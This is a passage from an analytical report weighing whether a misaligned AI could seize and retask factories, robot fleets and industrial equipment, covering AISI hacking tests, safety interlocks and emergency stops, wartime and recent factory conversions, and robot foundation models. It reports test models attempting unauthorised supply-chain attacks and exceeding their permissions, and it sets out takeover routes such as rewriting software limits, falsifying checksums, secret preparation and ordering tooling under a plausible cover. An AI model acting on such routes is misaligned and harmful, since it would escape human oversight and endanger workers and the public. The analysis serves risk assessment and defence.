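At $168 each, attacks on 1,000 similar networks would cost $168,000, and many copies of the model could carry them out at the same time. A human team would find that very hard to match. A thousand separate owners may therefore be a smaller obstacle to an AI than one would expect.

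Real networks could be harder or easier to attack than the simulated one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the simulated network, so the test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly as if they already had a foothold. However, a real company has staff to deceive and cloud systems to exploit, and AISI regards the results as a minimum estimate of the models' abilities. In a campaign against 1,000 companies, early victims could warn the rest, so the attacks would have to be nearly simultaneous or very hard to detect.

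AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. This makes the results more relevant to a misaligned AI, which might ignore its training or escape the filters around it, but a poor guide to what an ordinary user could do.

### From office networks to industrial equipment

A plant's office network is often a way towards its machines, so skill at breaking into office networks would help an AI trying to seize a factory, though it would still have to get from the office network to the machines. Cary and Cebul explain in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* that industrial systems are hard to attack because they have unusual structures, communicate in proprietary formats and mix office technology with specialised equipment. They also suggest that attackers could use machine learning to model an industrial process and so make fewer failed attempts, which they think would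 help attackers who were already skilled.

AISI has a range called Cooling Tower for this kind of target, which The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes as a simulated industrial control system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed there when AISI first tested it in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out that the model got stuck in the range's ordinary computer systems, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

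A newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published a few weeks later. This is direct evidence that AI can attack industrial systems in simulation, and December's models are probably better at it. But the range was small and undefended, and the model started with access to the network. A real plant has staff who may notice when a pump behaves oddly, and local safety circuits that can stop a machine whatever its software does.

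Even a perfect score would show only that an AI can attack a plant, which is closer to stopping or disturbing it than to running it. Nobody has published a comparable test in which an AI has to seize an unfamiliar factory and keep it producing.

*Cyber chief*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), nevertheless warned in November 2026 that the country would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. An NCSC official argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). This gap is presumably widest in power stations, where a defensive AI that overreacts could cause the shutdown it was meant to prevent.

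### AI that already runs the machines

An AI that already runs a fleet would not need to hack into it. Amazon introduced an AI model called DeepFleet in 2025 to coordinate its warehouse robots, and expected it to cut their travel time by 10%. Researchers at NLR, the American energy laboratory formerly called NREL, are working on autonomous systems to control scattered energy sources in real time. None of these systems is a general-purpose AI with plans of its own, but companies could later give such jobs to one.

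Directing machines is harder than stopping them, but much less so for an AI that already has permission to run them. An intruder has to learn how a warehouse works, while the AI running it already has the maps, the stock records and years of experience. That AI could keep the robots doing useful work and change only who benefits from it.

What the AI could do would depend on its job. An AI that only planned routes could cause a pile-up or halt a warehouse, but it couldn't rewrite the robots' software. One that wrote and released updates might be able to change everything the robots did. An owner can keep these jobs separate and put the passwords, an older version of the software and the site's manual controls out of the AI's reach.

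Recent tests give some reason to worry about AI with access to software releases. A supply-chain attack compromises software or a service that other organisations rely on, for example through a malicious robot update. AISI reports that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a separate incident during AISI's testing, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, and agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. These were cybersecurity tests that did not involve robots, so they are weak evidence that a model would seize a fleet, but better evidence that a model can exceed its permissions in pursuit of a task.

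The risk would be greatest if many robot makers used the same few AI models to write and check their software. A misaligned model could then put similar flaws into rival companies' products, so an owner who had bought robots from five makers as a precaution might still have the same back door in all of them.

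## What safety interlocks and emergency stops prevent

An AI that controlled all of a robot's ordinary software might still be unable to make it move, because industrial robots normally have a separate safety system that can stop them regardless of their programming. The basic component of this system is the safety interlock, which stops a machine or keeps it from starting when a guard is open or a person may be in danger. Interlocks are designed to prevent accidents, so whether they would also hinder a misaligned AI is mostly a matter of chance.

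### The safeguards of a robot cell

The main international standard for these robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). One part covers the robot itself and another covers the cell where it works. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, follows the previous edition but describes the equipment in more practical detail.

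A robot arm that welds car parts may work inside a fence, where opening the gate trips an interlock switch that stops the arm. Under the EU's new Machinery Regulation, the interlock must also keep the machine from starting until the gate is shut. If a worker could reach the arm before it came to rest, the gate must stay locked until the danger has passed.

Engineers often put a light curtain, a row of light beams, across the opening where parts enter the cell, because a fence would be in the way. Anything that breaks a beam stops the robot.

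Emergency stop buttons back up the other safeguards. A pressed button keeps the machine stopped until somebody deliberately releases it, and releasing it allows a restart but doesn't start the machine. One button may stop several machines, because the regulation requires it to stop related equipment that could be dangerous.

Programmers sometimes have to stand inside the fence while the arm has power. They guide it with a handheld control that has a three-position enabling switch, and the arm can move only while they hold the switch in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the arm, because a frightened person may do either. In this mode the arm can travel no faster than 250 mm a second.

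In some cells, people and robots work together without a fence. Sensors may slow the arm as a person approaches and stop it before they touch, or the robot may limit its speed and force so that a collision doesn't injure anyone. The 2025 revision includes guidance on this kind of work but avoids the term "collaborative robot" because, as ISO explains in Part 2, only an application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that is safe with an empty gripper would be dangerous holding a knife.

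After a stop, a worker typically has to fix the problem, leave the cell, shut the gate and press a reset button. *5.2.2 Manual reset function*, a clause in ISO 13849-1, requires the button to be outside the danger zone, in a place with a good view of the zone. After the reset, the robot still needs a separate start command before it moves.

In one OSHA accident report, a worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. This restored the beam, and the robot resumed its program and struck the worker.

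### Hardwired and programmable safety

Engineers keep safety functions separate from ordinary control because control software is complicated and changes often. If one program both moved the arm and checked its speed, a single mistake could cause a dangerous movement and disable the check. If the ordinary controller commands a dangerous movement on one day in 1,000, and an independent safety system fails to respond one time in 1,000, a dangerous movement would go unstopped on about one day in a million. This calculation works for random faults but not for an AI that can tamper with both systems.

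How well an interlock resists a misaligned AI depends on what it interrupts. The interlock can pause the robot's program, open the control circuit or cut power to the motors. Occupational Health & Safety (2018), a trade magazine, describes cutting motor power as the generally accepted choice. Without power, the motors could not turn even if an AI controlled the program and ignored a pause.

In a hardwired safety circuit, cables connect the gate switch and emergency stop buttons to relays that cut the power when any switch opens. Software cannot change this wiring. It also cannot override a mechanical limit, such as a steel block that keeps an arm from turning too far. Part 1 of ISO 10218 has separate rules for mechanical, electro-mechanical and software-only limits.

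Companies increasingly use configurable or programmable safety systems, according to ZVEI, a German industry association. A programmable safety controller contains duplicate parts and tests itself as it runs. The distributor DigiKey explains that the controller shuts down the affected equipment if, for example, a wire breaks. It finds faults that a simple relay might miss, and engineers can adapt it more easily when a plant changes. However, someone with enough access might alter its program. In 2017, attackers tampered with a programmable safety system at a petrochemical plant.

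Owners can detect some changes to safety settings by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from those settings. A checksum almost always changes when the settings do. OSHA calls this a quick way to see whether anything has changed since the last inspection. The EU regulation also requires machines to collect evidence of any intervention in their software, lawful or not. These measures help only if somebody checks the results and the AI has not falsified them. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 adds cybersecurity requirements, but only where cybersecurity affects safety.

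### Why interlocks barely limit retasking

Safety systems, whether hardwired or programmable, do not normally restrict what a robot makes. A fence works the same way whether the arm inside it welds car doors or weapon parts. Part 2 of ISO 10218 does not cover the hazards of processing materials such as metal or food. It also excludes military uses of robots but does not forbid them. An AI might find a guarded cell easier to run with nobody nearby, since fewer things would trip the safeguards.

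Some safeguards limit which jobs a seized robot could do. Mechanical stops restrict an arm's reach, and caps on speed and force could make a robot too slow or weak for heavy work. Owners are supposed to assess the risks of each new job, and OSHA wants separate assessments even for identical robots if they handle different parts. An AI that had seized the plant could skip these assessments, so they would delay it less than they would an honest owner.

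The EU regulation comes closest to banning retasking. It requires machines with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy to have control systems that keep them within their "defined task and movement space". According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so it will do little about robots already in use. Its effect on later ones will depend on how broadly makers define the task. A definition such as "handling objects in a factory" would exclude very little, far less than "welding door frames". If only software enforces the limit, an AI that could rewrite the software could remove it.

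### Stops that need a person

Interlocks are a bigger obstacle to running a factory without people. In an example from Fortress Safety's *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely*, a part has moved out of position, and an operator must enter the cell, adjust the part and restart the automatic cycle. An AI might be able to send the start command over a network, but it could not adjust the part or press a hardwired reset button that way.

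Clearing these stops could take only a few people. Suppose a plant has 100 cells, each cell stops an average of three times in an eight-hour shift, and each stop takes ten minutes to clear. That is 50 hours of work per shift, or about seven people. If they all walked out and the stops came at random, about 95 of the 100 cells would be stopped by the end of the first shift. These figures are hypothetical, and real plants differ greatly in how long they can run unattended. But they suggest that an AI would depend heavily on a few workers, and it might keep them working by continuing to pay them.

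A mobile robot with an arm could replace some of those workers. A reset circuit responds to any press of its button, so this part of the job takes little skill. Clearing a jam is harder, because the robot would have to recognise what had gone wrong and handle parts in unexpected positions.

Some stops do not need a manual reset. A safety equipment manual on ManualsHive requires one after an emergency stop but allows an automatic reset after a protective stop, which a sensor or an open gate can trigger. Omron's *What is a manual reset?* describes manual reset as a user-selectable feature of some light curtains. Robots that work beside people may also resume automatically once sensors confirm that everyone has left. Companies have good reason to use automatic restarts where they are safe, because waiting for a worker costs money. However, each automatic restart makes a plant slightly less dependent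 on people.

The same safeguards give people a simple way to resist, because anyone on site can stop a cell by opening its gate or pressing a button, without understanding its software. If the circuit is hardwired, an AI can't undo the stop remotely. It would need a worker or a robot inside the building, so people who wanted to keep the machines stopped would have to control access to the building.

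### Stops on vehicles and drones

A fixed robot arm is usually safe once its motors lose power and its brakes hold it. A machine that travels, flies or balances may be more dangerous without power, so its safety system often has to keep working until the machine reaches a safe place or position.

| Machine | Typical safe stop | Risk if the power simply fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed robot arm | Cut motor power and apply the brakes | Usually small |
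| Robotaxi | Brake, and pull over if possible | The car may stop in a dangerous place |
| Delivery drone | Land at a suitable spot | The drone falls |
| Humanoid | Sit or crouch before switching off | The robot falls over |

Getting a car to the kerb or a drone to a landing place takes sensors and navigation, so these stops are mostly software. Drone operators also use geofences, which are software boundaries that keep a drone out of places such as airports. An AI that could rewrite a drone's software could change these boundaries, but it could not move a steel fence that way.

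The EU regulation does not cover ordinary road cars, but it does cover autonomous mobile machinery such as driverless warehouse vehicles. Where a remote supervisor is appropriate, that person must be able to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate if this supervisory function is inactive. The supervisor can restart a stopped vehicle after checking the area by camera, so nobody may need to be on site.

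An AI that took over the supervisor's computer could use the same commands. The regulation limits these commands to stopping, starting and moving to safety, so the AI could not give a machine new work with them alone. People might also be able to halt a fleet by cutting its connection to the supervisors, unless the AI had already changed the machines' software.

The shutdown receivers that RAND proposes would add another way to stop machines remotely. Remote stops would help prevent an AI from using the machines, but not from obstructing people with them, because stopped cars can block streets, as Waymo's did in San Francisco.

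### Humanoid standards in 2026

IEEE (2025), an engineering association, notes that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when they stand still. A humanoid has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so cutting its power could make it fall on someone. This is a serious problem for everyday safety but a much smaller one when people are trying to stop a hijacked robot, because most of them would accept a fall. A physical power switch would therefore be useful even on a humanoid that normally needs a gentler stop. The EU regulation requires mobile machinery to have an easily accessible battery disconnect, but someone would have to get close enough to use it.

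ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for self-balancing industrial robots. According to the proposal for it, existing standards for industrial robots, driverless trucks and personal care robots did not cover these machines. The text was still a committee draft in June 2026. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, says the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so the standard may not be ready until mid-2028. It will not apply in places open to the public, or to robots that travel entirely under an operator's control.

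Le Fil Robotique reported in September 2026 on a guide to five ISO texts on the safety of humanoids and legged robots. ISO had not published any of them when the guide was written. Companies that sell humanoids in the EU will therefore probably have to comply with the Machinery Regulation from January 2027, before the main international standards for their products are ready.

Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that Chinese regulators have already approved six standards, including technical requirements for how humanoids perceive their surroundings. A government draft calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The draft proposes safety rules and unique identifiers for humanoids. The identifiers could help officials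 find out which robots are in use, information that participants in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise lacked.

For homes, ISO is updating its 12-year-old requirements for personal care robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the proposed version covers hazards and risk assessment but sets no limits and offers no testing methods. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less work on cybersecurity and standards. The first rules for household humanoids may therefore protect owners better against accidents, such as a robot falling on them, than against an intruder taking control of the robot.

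## How quickly factories can be switched to other products

A factory's tools limit what it can make far more than its safety systems, which barely limit it. In a plant that makes car doors, the robot arms may be the easiest part to adapt, since most of them could lift or weld something else, but nearly all the equipment around them fits only a door.

### What ties a factory to its product

A press shapes a car door's outer panel by squeezing sheet steel between two dies, heavy blocks of hardened steel that match the panel's shape. Fixtures, frames with clamps and locating pins, hold the panels in exact positions while robots weld them. The robots lift the panels with grippers shaped to fit them, and part feeders supply bolts one at a time, all facing the same way. Engineers call this product-specific equipment tooling. A robot arm can be reprogrammed to move differently, but making gearboxes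 instead of doors would also require different fixtures.

The layout is also designed for the door. Machines are arranged in the order of the production steps, and each has roughly the same number of seconds to finish its step. Suppliers deliver hinges, locks and window motors for that model. At the end of the line, gauges and cameras check each door against its specification, and engineers would have to replace these checks before they could identify defective gearboxes.

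The time a switch takes depends on how many of these things have to change:

| Change | What the plant needs | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Another version of a product, with its tooling ready | A stored program and perhaps a change of dies | Minutes or hours |
| A similar or very simple product | New grippers and fixtures, or a few small machines | Days or weeks |
| A complex new product | New production lines, suppliers and training | Months or years |

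In 1969, Toyota needed about four hours to change the dies on a large press. According to Shigeo Shingo, an engineer who advised the company, Toyota cut this to 90 minutes and then to three minutes, largely by doing most of the preparation while the press was still running. Toyota already owned both sets of dies, though, and making a new set for a car body can take months.

A new production line can start within days if the product is simple. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, General Motors took less than seven days to convert a site in Warren, Michigan, to face mask production, and expected to make up to 50,000 masks a day (IndyCar, 2020). A mask is a few layers of material with straps and a nose wire, so the machines are small and workers can learn the job quickly.

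The share of capacity that the first section counts as retaskable therefore depends on how long an AI can wait. A car plant could make little except cars during a two-week campaign, but within two years it could make many other things if somebody refitted it.

### American car makers in the Second World War

The American car industry's switch to war production is the main precedent for Kokotajlo's scenario, in which car plants convert to making robots. It went more slowly than some people had hoped. In December 1940 the union official Walter Reuther argued in *Speeches; Aircraft Production* that car plants were using only half their capacity and could adapt the rest to make planes. Papers Past's *Planes for Britain* reports that his plan called for 500 fighters a day, and that he expected there to be enough of them after six months to "swamp the Luftwaffe".

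William Knudsen, the president of GM, was less optimistic. He thought it would take 18 months to get the tools in place and another 18 to reach peak production, as Samantha L. Quigley recounts on the Warfare History Network site. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Planes* gives American output as 450 aircraft in May 1940, 1,380 a year later and 3,983 in May 1942. Output peaked at 9,113 in March 1944, almost four years after President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes, so even Knudsen was a little too hopeful. The peak was about 300 a day, well short of Reuther's 500, and aircraft companies built many of these planes.

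The government never carried out Reuther's plan in full, so nobody knows how much faster it would have been. Wayne State University's *Debate; Reuther Plan ‑ WPR and C.E. Wilson* (1942) records that Reuther and GM's new president were still arguing in March 1942 about whether the industry had converted as quickly as it could. But a lack of urgency can't explain the whole delay, because the car makers' equipment was so specialised. When Ford began making Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines, its existing tools could do only about 10% of the job, so it had to build new tools for the rest. Near the end of the war, the car industry expected to need "virtually 100 percent reconversion" before it could make cars again, according to a statement in FRASER, the St. Louis Fed's archive.

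Car makers did better with parts that resembled their own. They built more than half of the country's wartime aircraft engines, but Ford was the only company from outside the aircraft industry to deliver large numbers of complete planes. *The Jetmakers* describes the move into airframes, the bodies and wings of planes, as traumatic at times. Engines are mostly machined metal, which car makers knew how to produce, but airframes are thin aluminium sheet formed into complicated curves. Before the war, workers assembled planes largely by hand, and a plane cost 30 to 40 times as much per pound to build as a car, according to a Construction Physics article excerpted in New Savanna's *How the US manufactured 300K airplanes for WWII in five years* (2024).

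Some small plants switched with less trouble. GovInfo's *Converting Industry*, a wartime record, mentions an orange-squeezer plant that made gauges and a hair-curler plant that made clamps for aircraft production. Most of its examples involve small, simple goods, and many of the new products were tools or components for other factories. An AI could presumably find many such plants, but it would still need somewhere to assemble what they made.

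### The slow start at Willow Run

Ford built its B-24 bombers at Willow Run, near Detroit. Willow Run was a new plant, which Ford began in the spring of 1941, according to A. J. Baime, although people often cite it as a converted car factory. A car of the time had about 15,000 parts, while a B-24 had 450,000 parts and 360,000 rivets, according to Assembly Magazine. Ford found that drawings existed for only about 80% of the plane and that many contradicted one another. Its engineers redrew everything, turning 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000.

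Ford's Willow Run plant produced almost nothing for about two years. Harry Truman, then a senator leading an inquiry into waste in war production, went to see why. According to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, Ford's managers blamed changes to the bomber's design, and Truman was unimpressed. The managers had a point, since a small change to the plane could make an expensive die useless. Other makers, with less specialised tools, could adapt to changes more easily.

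Mass production did eventually raise output and lower costs. Assembly Magazine puts Willow Run's peak capacity in 1944 at 650 planes a month, while the other B-24 plants could each make at most one a day. The cost of a plane fell from $379,000 to $216,000. But by then the army had less use for B-24s and wanted the larger B-29.

Ford reused its engineers, its experience of moving assembly lines and some of its suppliers, but the building, most of the tooling and most of the workforce were new. The Henry Ford museum says that more than 15,000 women worked at the plant at its peak, about 35% of the workforce, which implies a total of about 43,000 workers.

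Detroit's car makers also built tanks, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Chrysler built them in another new factory, which delivered its first tanks in 1941, within a year of the contract. That was much quicker than Willow Run, probably because a tank is mostly heavy steel parts and machinery of kinds car makers already knew.

The war is therefore good evidence that an industrial country can change what it makes on a huge scale, but weaker evidence that existing factories can simply start making something else. American airframe companies employed 59,000 people in 1940 and 939,000 in 1943, and the country's yearly output of machine tools rose about fiftyfold during the war. An AI that captured the factories of 1940 would also have had to find those extra workers and tools.

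### General Motors and the ventilators

GM's ventilator project in 2020 is a better test of how quickly an existing building can be switched to another product. GM already had an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, and its partner, Ventec Life Systems, had a working ventilator. The two companies first spoke on 17 March, according to The BrandBerries' *First General Motors Ventec critical care VPro ventilators ready for delivery*, and a GM team flew to Seattle two days later to meet Ventec.

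Just Auto's *GM Kokomo plant will ship first 600 ventilators by end of April* reports that the companies had to find suppliers for hundreds of parts, design a new manufacturing process, convert the factory and hire staff. EV Design & Manufacturing reports that GM planned for a production team of more than 1,000 people, some of them new to the company, who got hands-on training before volume production began. The suppliers were probably more valuable than the building. ASME's *Automaker Supply Chains Breathe Life into Ventilators* explains that most ventilator plants make only tens of units a week, whereas a car maker can call on an extensive supply chain.

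GM's early ventilator forecast was far too high. In late March it expected to make 10,000 a month from mid-April, according to Fortune (2020). By mid-April it had delivered 10 and planned to ship a little over 600 by the end of the month. The full order of 30,000 took 154 days (Today's Medical Developments, *GM completes federal ventilator order*), an average of about 5,900 a month. The last one left the plant on 31 August, the date the government had set. ClickOnDetroit's *GM, Ford complete US contracts to build breathing machines* (2020) puts the cost at $489.4 million, or about $16,300 per ventilator.

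A month from a first phone call to a first delivery is very fast, but GM had unusual support from its union, local officials, the medical regulator and the White House. An AI that had openly seized the plant would have had none of this support, though it might have had all of it if it had given its orders through the company's managers and had a believable reason for the new product.

### Car and rail plants turning to defence

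The conversion of the train factory at Görlitz in eastern Germany is a more recent and less urgent example. The arms maker KNDS agreed in February 2025 to take over the factory from Alstom. Workers finished the last railway carriage that December, after 176 years of production, according to The Irish Times' *German factory retools from trains to tanks* (2025).

By June 2026 KNDS had converted more than half of the plant's 70,000 square metres of production space, according to KNDS's *Görlitz Builds the Future* (2026). The plant was already making hulls and turret housings for Leopard 2 tanks and modules for Boxer armoured vehicles. It was still preparing to make turret housings for a third vehicle, the Puma. KNDS originally said the full conversion would take until 2027, so the work seems roughly on schedule.

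KNDS could reuse the halls and the workers' skill with large metal structures. A railway carriage and a tank hull are both big welded bodies, so this switch is easier than most. Even so, Militarnyi's *KNDS plans to turn railcar plant into an armored vehicle plant* cites a Der Spiegel report that the company planned to spend tens of millions of euros. The plant doesn't make whole tanks. It relies on other sites, and sends the vehicle cabins it fits out to Munich for painting.

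The plant kept a smaller human workforce. Alstom had employed about 700 people there, and KNDS promised to keep 350 to 400. The Irish Times reported doubts about a promise to keep 300, including one estimate that only a fifth of that number would stay. *KNDS will Beschäftigtenzahl in Görlitz Schritt für Schritt erhöhen* (2026) reports 300 employees in June 2026, though some may be new recruits. KNDS expected to have 400 by the end of the year.

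An AI in a hurry might have converted Görlitz faster, because Alstom kept building carriages there for most of 2025. Volkswagen will stop making cars at Osnabrück in summer 2027, and under a planned sale the site would then switch gradually to defence work, according to Evertiq's *Volkswagen's Osnabrück plant to be converted into defence manufacturing hub* (2026). Much of the delay in that conversion will also be commercial, as one business ends and another finds customers.

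In France, Renault has redesigned military drones to suit its factories. The government approached the company about making drones in July 2024, and six defence firms let its engineers take theirs apart. Blick's *Renault va produire des drones-kamikazes moins chers* (2026) reports that the engineers began by counting the screws and found 200 in a drone with a one-metre wingspan. A screw takes about four seconds to fit and a clip about half a second, according to a former manager at the parts maker Valeo. Renault replaced carbon fibre with plastic in one drone and simplified another so that robots could weld it. In October 2026 its drone lines had not yet started up and it was still waiting for orders.

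Other firms hope to move faster. *France's drone production shifts from policy ambition to factory floor* (Loeve and Guillaume, 2026) reports that the drone maker Delair and the car-parts supplier Schaeffler agreed in June 2026 to set up a French line that would make about 100 drones a day by November. Renault's target for its drone with the defence company Thales is up to 1,000 a month from 2027. These are plans, and GM's forecast for April 2020 is a reason to treat them cautiously. But Renault's method would suit an AI well, because redesigning a product takes thought and some testing, while replacing a factory's machines takes much more physical work.

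### The machines that switch most easily

Some machines need little or no product-specific tooling. A machining centre is a computer-controlled machine that mills and drills metal and changes its own cutters from a built-in magazine. With a new program, a suitable fixture and the right cutters, it can make almost any part that fits inside it and its tools can reach. A flexible manufacturing system links several of these machines with automatic carriers that move parts between them, so it can switch between parts of different shapes without anyone rearranging the line.

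A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers from a digital design, so it needs no dies. In March 2020 the Italian firm Isinnova copied a scarce valve for hospital breathing equipment and printed about 100 within days. GM took a month to deliver its first ventilators and another five months to finish the order, but a ventilator also contains motors, sensors and electronics, which an ordinary 3D printer can't make.

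Flexible machines, such as 3D printers, are slow. In a hypothetical case, a printer makes a plastic part every two hours, while a moulding machine makes one every 30 seconds after an eight-week wait for its mould. The printer has made 672 parts by the time the mould arrives, but the moulding machine passes that total in about six hours. This difference in speed is why companies print prototypes and spare parts but mould things they need by the million. An AI could make parts faster by using 100 printers, if it could find them and supply them all with material.

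The choice of materials is also limited. Printers work with many plastics and some metals, but metal parts often need heat treatment and machining afterwards. Machining centres need metal bars, plates or castings from other plants, and they can't make chips, batteries or rubber seals. An AI might therefore get more from both kinds of machine by using them to make grippers, fixtures and moulds for other factories. For example, a printed plastic gripper could be ready overnight and allow a faster machine to start work.

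An AI choosing what to seize would face a trade-off between flexibility and output. A workshop of machining centres could switch products within days but would produce little. A car plant could produce a great deal, but only after somebody replaced the tooling on most of its equipment.

### How much time AI planning could save

AI could shorten some parts of a conversion much more than others. The figures below are a hypothetical example of a fairly complex new product in an existing building, with the steps done one after another:

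| Step | Weeks with ordinary planning | Weeks with very capable AI planning |
|---|---|---|
| Design the product and the process | 10 | 1 |
| Program the machines | 4 | 1 |
| Find suppliers and agree orders | 4 | 2 |
| Make dies, moulds and fixtures | 12 | 9 |
| Ship and install equipment | 6 | 5 |
| Run trials and correct faults | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **40** | **20** |

In this example, AI halves the conversion time. More than half of the saving comes from design and programming, which fall from 14 weeks to two. Even if AI did the design, programming and search for suppliers instantly, the conversion would still take 16 weeks.

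Redrawing the B-24 is the kind of work that AI could speed up most. Software could check thousands of drawings for contradictions far faster than Ford's engineers did, update them all whenever the design changed, and simulate the assembly line before anyone built it. But if a part's shape changed, somebody would still have to recut the steel die used to form it.

AI could save less time on toolmaking, because a cutter breaks if it removes hardened steel too fast and heat treatment takes a set number of hours. Better planning could still shorten the queue for a machine and reduce failed attempts, and an AI might choose a design that needed fewer dies. Moving and installing equipment also takes time. A press can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and it needs a foundation, a crane and a heavy power supply at its destination.

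Trial runs are harder to judge. Simulation could find many faults in advance, and an AI that had converted one plant could use everything it learned at the next. Boeing needed more than 140,000 hours of labour to assemble a B-17 bomber in 1941 and fewer than 20,000 in 1944. AI might shorten such learning considerably, especially if it could instruct each worker directly. Still, somebody has to make real parts and test them, because materials vary and worn machines don't behave exactly as a simulation predicts.

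An AI could also do much of the work before it seized anything. If it had finished the designs, programs and list of suppliers in secret, the switch in the example would take 16 weeks after the takeover instead of 20. If it already ran the company's purchasing, it might order the dies and fixtures in the company's name too, leaving seven weeks of installation and trials. Each order would leave a record and involve more people who might ask what the parts were for, although saying they were for a plausible new product could satisfy most of them.

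During those last seven weeks, riggers would have to move the machines, electricians connect them, and technicians adjust them until the parts came out right. Unless robots could do the refitting, an AI would need these people to keep turning up for work.

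## General-purpose robots and the models that control them

A robot that could do the work of riggers and electricians would make an AI much less dependent on those workers. It could also change jobs with only new instructions, whereas a door plant needs new dies and fixtures. Such robots would raise the retaskable share in the first section's accounting, but existing robots are far from able to do this work. Researchers disagree about whether the obstacle is the robots' software or their bodies.

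### How a robot foundation model works

Engineers program an ordinary factory arm to repeat fixed movements. A robot foundation model instead calculates movements from camera images and a written instruction, so one model can do many jobs. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model from the company Physical Intelligence that works in four steps:

1. The model receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, along with the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "clean the kitchen".
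2. A planner breaks the instruction into short steps, such as opening the fridge door. An image generator can also draw how the scene should look a few seconds later.
3. A vision-language model, which developers have already trained on pictures and text, interprets all this. A smaller network attached to it turns the result into movement commands.
4. The network produces 50 commands at a time, enough for one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and the model then calculates a new batch from fresh images.

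The robot can therefore correct itself two or three times a second.

Training starts with demonstrations, which people usually give by operating a robot remotely. Developers then adjust the model, π, to make the recorded movements as probable as possible by maximising the average of log π(*a* | *o*, *c*), where *a* is the next batch of movements, *o* is the robot's latest sensor readings and *c* is the instruction and any other context.

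A model trained this way will imitate clumsy demonstrations as readily as good ones. Physical Intelligence therefore labels its recordings with their speed, any mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5. When the model is in use, the company prompts it for a quality score of 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry test, adding lower-quality recordings kept improving a model trained with these labels but could make a model trained without them worse.

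Robots can also learn from simulation and practice. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that the company trained the balance and movement layer of its humanoids' software entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments. Figure varied the conditions so that the skills would carry over to real robots. Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to train earlier, specialised models through practice at making coffee, building boxes and folding laundry. It then trained a general model, π0.7, partly on recordings of that practice, and π0.7 performed about as well as the specialised models.

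### Unfamiliar tasks and places

An AI that seized a robot would often need it to do a job it wasn't trained for. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time at tasks in its training data. Its success rate falls to 60–80% on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them. They acknowledge that with so much training data, it is hard to be certain which tasks are new.

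The company's most striking test involved folding shirts. It had collected no laundry data on one of its robots, a pair of long, heavy arms, and had recorded most of its folding data on much lighter arms. The model succeeded in 80% of its attempts to fold shirts with the heavy arms, using a different grip from the one people had demonstrated. Ten of the company's most experienced remote operators, who were also new to folding shirts with those arms, succeeded in 80.6% of their attempts.

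Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that its robots had never been in. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the robots completed 56% of their attempts to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They had trained for these chores elsewhere.

The companies ran these tests on their own models. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model, and found an average success rate of only 24% on unseen tasks. Even on tasks it had trained on, the model's results varied: it took meat off a grill every time but never fitted a part onto a square peg. The newer model would probably do better, but an average can hide complete failure at a particular task.

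Longer jobs are harder still. On RoboCasa365, a benchmark that tests models on 50 simulated household tasks, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 57.4% for a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings. *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) reports 58.1% for another model, whose success rate was 80.8% on simple tasks it had seen in training but only 30.6% on unfamiliar combinations of steps.

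Small error rates add up over a long job. If a robot has a 95% chance of completing each step and can't correct its mistakes, it will finish a 20-step job only about 36% of the time. With a 99.9% chance per step, it will finish 98% of the time. A robot can recover from some mistakes, such as dropping a bolt, but not from others, such as cracking a silicon wafer.

An AI might get more out of a robot by giving it better instructions. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 failed when asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, but succeeded when a person talked it through the job one step at a time. They then trained a planner on those spoken steps, and the planner guided the robot about as well as the person had. A capable AI could presumably coach thousands of robots at once in this way, even if it were bad at controlling motors itself.

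A misaligned AI might not need a specialised robot model to control robots. *MotorMind* (2026) describes a general vision-language model that controls a robot by choosing from a set of basic movements, with no training on robot data for the task. If this approach works well outside the laboratory, progress in ordinary AI models would carry over to robots more directly.

### Factory trials and remote operators

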